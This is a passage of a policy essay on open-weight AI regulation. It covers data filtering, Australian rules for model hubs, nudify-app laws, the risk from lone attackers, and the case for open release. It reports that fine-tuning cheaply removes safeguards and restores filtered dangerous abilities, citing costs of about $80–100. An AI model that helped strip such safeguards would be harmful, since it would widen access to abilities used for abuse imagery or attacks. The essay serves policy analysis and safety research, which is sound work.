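Users can still switch to another developer's model, though. DeepSeek's model scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro, so a hacker who wants an open model has little reason to use Moonshot's. Restraint by one developer has the same weakness as a block on one pirate site, because the people turned away already know of alternatives.

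### Can users put the ability back?

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch after filtering out text related to dangerous biology. The models knew much less about that subject but did as well on others as models trained on unfiltered text. They also withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models given safeguards only after training. Those safeguards mostly hide knowledge the model still has, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject.

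Reversing data filtering is still inexpensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. Their own experiments used models trained on proteins instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them, especially the larger models. But even for the largest, retraining restored the lost performance for about $80.

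Besides paying for computing, the user needs suitable data and the skill to use both. O'Brien and colleagues note that a fairly harmless set of research data and tests on dangerous subjects cost more than $200,000 to make, and they think data could be the main obstacle. Data is probably a smaller obstacle for hacking, because security researchers publish the details of many software flaws. A filtered model can also use information that it gets in a question or finds with a search tool.

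Only one person has to retrain the model. If they upload the restored version, everyone else can download it, just as 4chan members share model variants that most of them could not have made. A developer's filtering will therefore last longer if model hubs remove restored versions quickly.

Filtering works less well for images. Child-safety groups have recommended removing pictures of children from training sets that contain adult sexual material, so that a model cannot combine the two. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a harmless substitute, pictures of children wearing glasses. The best automatic method found 94% of the children in the training data, which would leave millions of pictures in the largest datasets. The researchers concluded that current filtering gives limited protection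 in closed models and none in open-weight ones, where users can undo it with further training. Filtering also made the models worse at generating innocent subjects, such as playgrounds.

These results fit O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost anything. The appearance of the human body is not specialised knowledge either. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) adds that nobody knows how complete the filtering would have to be. Researchers cannot fully test a model because making the images is a crime even for them.

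A filtering rule for new image models would also leave the old ones in circulation. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) points out that many models trained on unfiltered data are still easy to obtain. Offenders who find a new model unhelpful can keep using an old one and lose only any improvement in quality the new one would have offered.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), enough fine-tuning can undo any current safeguard on an open model, so developers can only hope to make removing safeguards burdensome enough to deter people. That burden may be enough to deter casual users.

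### Australia's rules for model hubs

Australia sets duties specifically for hubs in eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), which took effect on 22 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard covers the most serious material, including child sexual exploitation and pro-terror content, and eSafety (2026) confirms that this includes computer-generated material. eSafety's later *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) gives hubs a separate list of duties for other age-restricted and harmful material.

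The legal term for a hub is "model distribution platform". eSafety's *Fact sheet registration DIS Standard* (2024) defines it as an online service whose purposes include making machine learning models available and which lets users upload them. eSafety's *Fact sheet Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024) clarifies that only services hosting other people's models count. The category therefore covers Hugging Face but not a developer that offers its own model on its own website, even if the file is the same.

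eSafety used these rules in 2025. It found that Australians had downloaded models from hubs such as Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children and survivors of abuse. After eSafety raised concerns about compliance, Hugging Face changed its terms of service. Everyone with an account must now take steps to minimise the risks of any model they upload, specifically to prevent people from using it to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, as Cyber Daily reported that November. If Hugging Face does not enforce the terms, it could face penalties under the Online Safety Act, according to BABL AI's *eSafety Forces Major ‘Nudify’ Provider Out of Australia*.

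This is a better result than most of those Ofcom and eSafety got from harmful sites. Hugging Face stayed in Australia, and the new terms apply to all account holders, not only Australian ones. It is a well-known company with business customers and a reputation to protect. Harmful models are also a small part of what it hosts, so it could give them up without losing its purpose, whereas an archive set up to save deleted deepfake models could not.

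To enforce the terms, Hugging Face has to find the harmful models, and a general image model can be used for harm even if nothing in its description suggests it. The new wording concerns children and terrorism, so it does little for an adult woman whose former boyfriend has trained a variant on her photographs. A rule like Civitai's ban on models of real people would help her more. Medeiros and colleagues regard that ban as proof that hubs can act effectively, though volunteers saved copies of some of the models.

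### Laws on nudify tools and abuse-image models

Many users never visit a hub, because a hosted app runs the model for them. eSafety classes some nudify apps, along with pornography generators, as "high impact generative AI", which covers services without sufficient controls to reduce the risk that users will generate the most restricted kinds of material. An app leaves the category if its controls make such material unlikely, so operators have a reason to add controls. Australia's new notices to app stores and search engines instead depend on an app's main purpose.

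British regulation has concentrated on the services where images spread. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks to adopt measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes spreading on their platforms. Ofcom also fined a nudify service for lacking age checks. But in February 2025 the Home Office announced plans to criminalise possessing, creating or distributing AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images. The offence would apply to such a model even before anyone had used it.

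A 2024 European Union directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making a sexual deepfake and sharing it publicly without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. The offence concerns the image and the person who shares it, whatever tool they used.

Medeiros and colleagues argue that recent laws pay too little attention to tools and their suppliers. Their criticism is strongest for model variants made for one harmful purpose. A law against tools "designed" for abuse images can cover a variant trained to produce them, but it would be hard to apply to a general image model that millions of people use for other things. If legislators widened the offence to cover general models, an artist might break the law by owning one.

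Action against apps probably protects schoolchildren more than any other group. Since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported that pupils used nudify tools on classmates, according to figures that Medeiros and colleagues cite. A pupil who loses a convenient app can try another or learn to run a model at home, but running one takes time, a suitable computer and some persistence. Pressure on payment and search firms also makes apps harder to sell and find, but it has little effect on people who trade files for free.

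A penalty against an individual user, like the one against Anthony Rotondo, applies wherever that person goes online. But if someone makes images at home and doesn't show them to anyone, neither the developer nor an app company will have a record of it. The police will usually learn of the images only after the person shares one or someone else finds one on that person's computer.

### Where the comparison with forums fails

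When suppliers withdrew from Kiwi Farms, its activity fell by half. But someone with a copy of an image model on their own computer no longer depends on a supplier who could withdraw.

The largest models are a partial exception. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each takes up only half a byte, the model fills:

$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 1.4 \text{ terabytes}$$

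That is far more memory than a home computer has, so most people who want to use K3.1 Pro have to rent powerful machines or pay a company to run it for them. Either supplier could refuse a customer or watch for signs of an attack. This opportunity may not last, since developers keep finding ways to get similar abilities out of smaller models.

The comparison fails more seriously when one user could do great harm. Half as many posts on a hate forum is a real improvement for the people it targets. If the danger is a cyberattack on a hospital system or the release of a pathogen, the number of people in the community matters much less than whether anyone in it succeeds. Suppose that *N* people try, and that each has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding. The chance that at least one does is:

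$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

With 1,000 people and a 0.1% chance each, that comes to 63%. Driving away half of them lowers it only to 39%. The real effect would probably be smaller still, because bans and blocks mostly drive away casual members. If ten experts in the group have a 5% chance each and the other 990 people have none, the total risk is 40%, and it stays at 40% when 900 of the others leave. (All these figures are invented.)

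For dangers of this kind, a regulator gains little from shrinking the community. It has to either make the ability to cause harm harder to get, which means acting before a model is released, or protect the likely targets.

Sexual deepfakes are much closer to the forum cases. Much of the harm comes from large numbers of people with little skill, who depend on an app, on model variants that others have made or on someone who will answer their questions. Each person who gives up may mean one fewer victim, so partial measures are worthwhile even when the committed members get round them.

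### The case for open release

Every restriction on open weights puts some of their benefits at risk. UK AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, open collaboration and safety research. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. A business that has built a product on an open model can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices or closes. Outside researchers also need weights to study how models work. Without access to weights, *Deep Ignorance* could not have tested how well filtering resists retraining, and its team published its own models so that others could continue the work.

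Open weights also promote competition. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes an analyst who argues that publishing weights lets a company like Moonshot gain influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself. If only the richest companies could offer strong models, customers would have less choice and a few firms would decide what everyone may use AI for.

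Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders because more organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. That is true, but attackers can use the same model on the same systems. Defenders gain an advantage only if they find the flaws first and then repair them, and the owners of neglected old systems are among the least likely to do so.

Some supporters of open release say that regulation should address only the risk a model adds beyond existing tools. Banning a new image model achieves little if ten older ones make equally convincing fakes. The argument can also apply to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor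 Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have done little to limit access to this knowledge.

A good reply is that each release changes what the next one is compared with. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). About three months later, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the hacking tasks, up from K3's 33%. But K3.1 Pro added nothing compared with DeepSeek's 85.7%. If every developer is allowed to match the most capable open model and go slightly further, open models can reach any level of danger without any single release looking important.

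It is fairer to compare an open-weight model with what people can already do unsupervised than with closed models. Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro partly by saying that it remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But a closed model's developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban customers, and nobody can do this for a copy on a criminal's own machine.

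Added risk is still the right test for most models, including most image generators, because a stricter test would lose the benefits of openness and add very little safety. For the few abilities that could let one person cause a disaster, a fixed limit makes more sense, regardless of what existing open models can already do.

### Would strict rules move release abroad?

For British, Australian and American regulators, the most capable open models already come from abroad. The Chinese model K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Anthropic's June model on UK AISI's hacking tests. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and its later results suggest that the gap has broadly held.

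If the United States banned its own companies from publishing weights, users everywhere could still download K3.1 Pro and whatever Moonshot published next. The ban would reduce competition and push researchers towards Chinese models without removing many dangerous capabilities. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights and American ones continued, open models might fall further behind closed ones for a while. The extra time could help defenders repair software, but dangerous capabilities would still become available.

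Chinese developers have strong reasons to keep publishing model weights. An analyst quoted in Scientific American says American export controls have left them short of advanced chips, which makes it more attractive to let other companies run their models. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access to K3 while other companies host it.

China is developing its own rules, however. A week before the K3.1 Pro announcement, the Chinese government proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws, AsiaOne reported. If the final rules covered published weights, they could affect the leading open models more than any Western law. A Chinese standards committee has also called on model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and specify prohibited uses, according to *Frontier Open-Weight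 AI Risk Management Framework*.

Western regulators also have some influence over Chinese models through hubs. Moonshot distributes K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, an American company that has already changed its terms because of Australian law. A hub could set conditions for hosting developers' most capable models. If the conditions were too strict, developers would upload the files to a Chinese hub or their own websites, and committed users would follow them.

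A demand for information would be less likely than a ban to drive developers away. Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison as Moonshot, with and without dangerous material removed. Hubs could require this comparison and a test of how much retraining is needed to restore the missing ability. Governments and software companies would then know roughly how long they had to prepare before anyone could download a model with that ability.
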